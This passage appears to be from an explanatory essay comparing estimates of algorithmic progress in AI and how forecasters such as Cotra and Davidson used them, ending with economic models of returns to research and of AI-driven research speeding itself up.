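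The rate of progress then also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Mixture of experts, a later refinement in which only part of the model processes each word, makes a Transformer about twice as efficient at any size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models of this kind gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM. The same series gains nothing from year to year compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it is about twice as efficient at every size.

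The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations while the conclusions extend to about 10^23, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. Still, their experiments are the most direct test so far of an assumption built into Epoch's formula. If they are right, algorithmic progress will slow unless developers keep increasing training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that increase at a factor of five per year for the leading language models.

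### What each estimate holds fixed

Other recent estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold per year, mostly because they hold different things constant. The strictest comparison comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of next-word prediction as fast as possible. The rules fix the training data and the approximate size of the model. The contest starts from a version of the 2019 model GPT-2, so it gives a rough measure of progress between 2019 and 2026, about 1.6-fold per year. Contestants tune for this one task, and some of their tricks probably wouldn't work on larger models.

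Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the data as well as the training recipe. They combined recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency over the six years, and newer data alone gave a 12-fold gain. Together they gave about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains. That is 1.57-fold per year. The models were small, trained with at most 10^19 operations.

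Byrnes reached a similar view of data from a different example. Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% per year. Byrnes has no experience of training language models, but these guesses are consistent with the small-scale experiments.

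Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running finished models rather than training them. In *The Price of Progress*, they found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between 2024 and 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at models that any company can download and run, because their prices should stay close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a factor of about 3 per year to algorithms.

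That is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for training, but Byrnes argues that the match is a coincidence. Byrnes thinks that running costs fell mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model costs less to run, but developers have to train the larger one first.

Distillation can also inflate estimates of training efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation may partly explain the highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the models that set a record for the least training compute at a given level of ability, and finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025. This rate measures how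 fast others can catch up with a leader more than how fast the leader improves.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, training images | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet, number of images | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Next-word prediction | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training | Next-word prediction, data | 2.1× at the scale of leading models | 11 months |
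| Gundlach and colleagues, running costs | Benchmark score, hardware prices | 3× | 8 months |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Next-word prediction, data, model size | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy tests | 1.57× | 18 months |
| MIRI | General ability score | 16–60× | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability | 10× | 4 months |

The last row is Ho's own best guess, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It is much higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho has also become less confident in the 2024 result, which relied on the assumption that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, showed that without this assumption the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

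Ho doubts that dependence on scale can explain everything, because models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely cause, and Ho suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for what these studies measure. But Patel and Han caution that careful selection of text may help large models less than small ones, since a large model has room to learn from poor text as well.

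## How forecasters used the report

The economist Robin Hanson saw an early draft and had written about one of its findings by June 2013, two months before MIRI released the report. Algorithms seemed to have kept pace with computer hardware to within a factor of two. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and Hanson knew of almost nothing else so widely useful that had improved as fast. Huge companies develop chips through closely coordinated research, while algorithms come from many small groups that copy each other and work mostly on their own problems. Hanson thought two such different processes were unlikely to progress at the same rate unless they shared a cause.

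Hanson favoured hardware as the cause. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't try most of them until computers are fast enough, so algorithms improve at the pace of hardware. He found the alternatives weaker. Many digital technologies improve slowly, so being digital isn't enough to explain fast progress. People in both fields give little credit to better programming tools, and chip makers don't describe new algorithms as what drives each generation of chips.

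Hanson predicted from this that progress would slow for serial algorithms, which run one step after another, but continue for parallel ones, which run many steps at once, until parallel hardware slowed too. He expected this because processors were no longer gaining much speed at serial work but were still gaining at parallel work. He thought governments would do better to fund hardware research, because better algorithms would arrive anyway, if a little later. He also saw less prospect of huge gains from self-improving algorithms, the possibility MIRI cared about.

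On 5 June Hanson added a rival explanation. Researchers may already know of better algorithms but switch to them only as computers grow, because some methods have a large initial overhead and are faster only on large problems. The 2012 ImageNet result fits this explanation well, since convolutional networks were an established technique that graphics processors made practical at a larger size.

The match between algorithmic and hardware progress that Hanson wanted to explain now looks much looser. Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware, while most estimates for machine learning show faster progress than hardware. The prediction about serial algorithms has not done well either. MIP algorithms improved more than hardware after 2001, although part of that gain came from running in parallel.

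Grace's headline estimate became a standard reference. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeated the 50–100% range "with low confidence" and said that the group had not recently examined the topic carefully. In 2017 AI Impacts added a note that the findings had not been updated since 2013 and that machine learning had sped up. The page adds no independent support, since Grace helped to found AI Impacts and most of the page is excerpts from her report. In 2024 Ho and colleagues still summarised earlier work, including studies of solvers and game playing, as showing algorithmic gains on a par with Moore's law.

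### The route into Cotra's forecast

The most influential forecast to use the report was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" study, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. The estimates came from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Cotra then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

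Cotra knew of Grace's report but chose not to examine it in detail, for reasons Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Grace wrote it largely before the deep-learning boom and mostly about programs that didn't use deep learning. Its results were also hard to convert into the quantity Cotra needed, the fall in computation required for a fixed task. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, who knew the report and thought it consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

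That range is faster than much of the progress Grace reported. Her summary figure for the SAT competitions, 5–15% a year, means a halving time of roughly 4 to 13 years. Even in the underlying competition data, two of the three whole-period rates are slower than Christiano's range. Her headline estimate, that algorithms progressed at 50–100% of hardware's pace, means a halving time of two to four years if hardware doubles every two years. Only the MIP solvers, which doubled in speed every year, had a halving time shorter than 13 months.

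Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown, who had measured a 16-month halving time for image recognition. They had also extended Grace's MIP series and found a halving time of about 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra therefore got the MIP data in two ways, through Christiano's reading and through Hernandez and Brown's paper.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than either source suggested, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. The measured tasks were narrow and had clear scores that many researchers could work directly to improve. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly, through methods developed for other tasks. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Grace had given a similar warning about benchmarks.

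Small differences in a yearly rate become very large when compounded:

| Assumption | Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest | 3.5 years | 1.2× | 7× |
| Christiano, slow end | 36 months | 1.3× | 10× |
| Cotra, fastest | 2 years | 1.4× | 32× |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7× | 180× |
| Christiano, fast end | 13 months | 1.9× | 600× |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 7.6 months | 3× | 59,000× |

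Epoch's figure is rounded from 2.7, which gives about 20,000. With either figure, a decade of progress at Epoch's rate is equivalent to hundreds of times more computation than a decade at Cotra's fastest rate.

Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve after 2020. The limit was a factor of 100 for the hypotheses that required the least computation and 100,000 for the one that required the most. With a threefold improvement each year, algorithms would reach the lower limit in just over four years. Correcting the rate alone would therefore have changed the forecast less than the table suggests. The slowest halving times also applied to the hypotheses that required the least computation, where faster progress would have brought the date forward the most.

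By 2023 forecasters had a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI built a forecasting model on its computer-vision estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. Epoch too allowed for the possibility that progress towards transformative AI would differ from progress in vision, and the model's published settings multiply the rate by a factor with a median of about two thirds. The median ceiling on algorithmic progress was about 5 orders of magnitude. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, but Epoch estimated the computation required differently from Cotra, so the earlier date can't be attributed entirely to faster algorithms.

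### What went wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch's data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had published an extended version of her model in 2023. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computation were fairly close. They had assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, whereas Epoch's figure was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this algorithmic error accounts for about three quarters of their underestimate of yearly growth.

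Alexander calls this the main error and thinks that correcting it alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives more mixed results. Epoch's rates for computation and algorithms together moved the date of full economic automation from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That assumption cut the computation required for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. By itself, it moved the date to 2032, so the computation required mattered at least as much in that model as the rate of progress.

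Cotra's algorithmic rate was too low mostly because of the data available in 2020. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time unchanged, she would have assumed 1.7-fold progress a year, still well below Epoch's 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that difference makes up between two thirds and three quarters of the gap between her rates and Epoch's. Alexander attributes the difference to the ease of matching AlexNet, but Epoch's vision model suggests that this explains only a small part of it.

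Cotra's decision to assume slower progress accounts for the rest. It was a reasonable precaution, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model's results were too certain because it used a single value for the rate instead of a range.

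Cotra's neglect of Grace's report probably did little harm. The report's headline figure implies a halving time of two to four years, almost the same as the 2 to 3.5 years that Cotra chose. A closer reading would have confirmed her assumption. LeCun hinted at faster progress in his email but gave no rate that she could have used.

### What research effort buys

All these forecasts extrapolate a rate. Grace had also wanted to know how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, which matters more once AI systems do the research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure this with a standard equation from growth economics:

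growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort eventually brings r doublings of efficiency.

Whether r is above or below 1 matters for an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if r is above 1 (λ > β) and falls if r is below 1.

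The best data come from the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the test games its developers ran to check proposed changes. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the testing sped up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slowed it by about 28%. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high and above the threshold instead of below it.

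For four other areas they had only one long-run rate of progress each, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They combined these figures with weak prior assumptions about the exponents.

| Area | Assumed doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
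| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The high value for SAT solving depends on a weak estimate of a two-year doubling time, which nobody had measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from Moore's law and Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues' simple ratio, before the statistical adjustment, was 4.2. It would be about 2.6 with the 3.2-year halving time from Grace's repeated problems, and about 1.3 with her round figure of 10% a year.

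Davidson's 2023 model used a return to research inputs of 1.25. Crox kept that value and had to assume that research inputs grew 2.4-fold a year to reproduce Epoch's threefold annual progress, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, also uses 1.25 and credits it to Erdil and colleagues. The value is a convenient middle choice from estimates that range from 0.8 to 3.5, most with intervals that include 1.

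The same parameter matters in two 2025 studies published by Forethought, a research organisation. Davidson and Daniel Eth asked whether automated AI research could set off an explosion through better software alone, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden asked how fast and large it would be. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite work by Eth and Davidson and by Erdil and colleagues as evidence that past software progress would not have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers, so AI would have to add to the research effort for progress to accelerate.

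The main objection is that AI research needs computers as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If new ideas are useless until someone tests them at scale, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed set of machines would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Hanson made a similar argument in 2013. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. The Stockfish estimate can't settle the question either, because its measure of effort was a count of computer experiments.

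Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress is already speeding itself up. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, researcher numbers and experimental computing had each been growing roughly threefold a year. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff at the company reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using a recent model, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point, below the 15% needed.

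The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, as Cotra's did. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated in 2026, and research effort still grew threefold, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, which the reported productivity gain would meet. But effort has probably been growing faster too, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is plausible, but the data can't rule out the opposite.

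### When AI does the research

Grace cautioned that AI systems doing research might make faster progress than the historical record shows, and by 2026 there was some direct evidence on this. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat human researchers at optimisation problems when the humans have 8 to 40 hours, though the models still do badly at complex debugging. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

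The optimisation results are measurements of performance on particular tasks, like those Grace collected for solvers and chess programs. Forecasts of training compute need these measured gains rather than better theoretical bounds, because a method with a better bound may still be slower at every problem size people use.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network, where ideas are expensive to test. Some of the easily checked work has limited room for improvement, so measured gains can also run out. If code already runs at half the speed a chip allows, researchers can at most double its speed.
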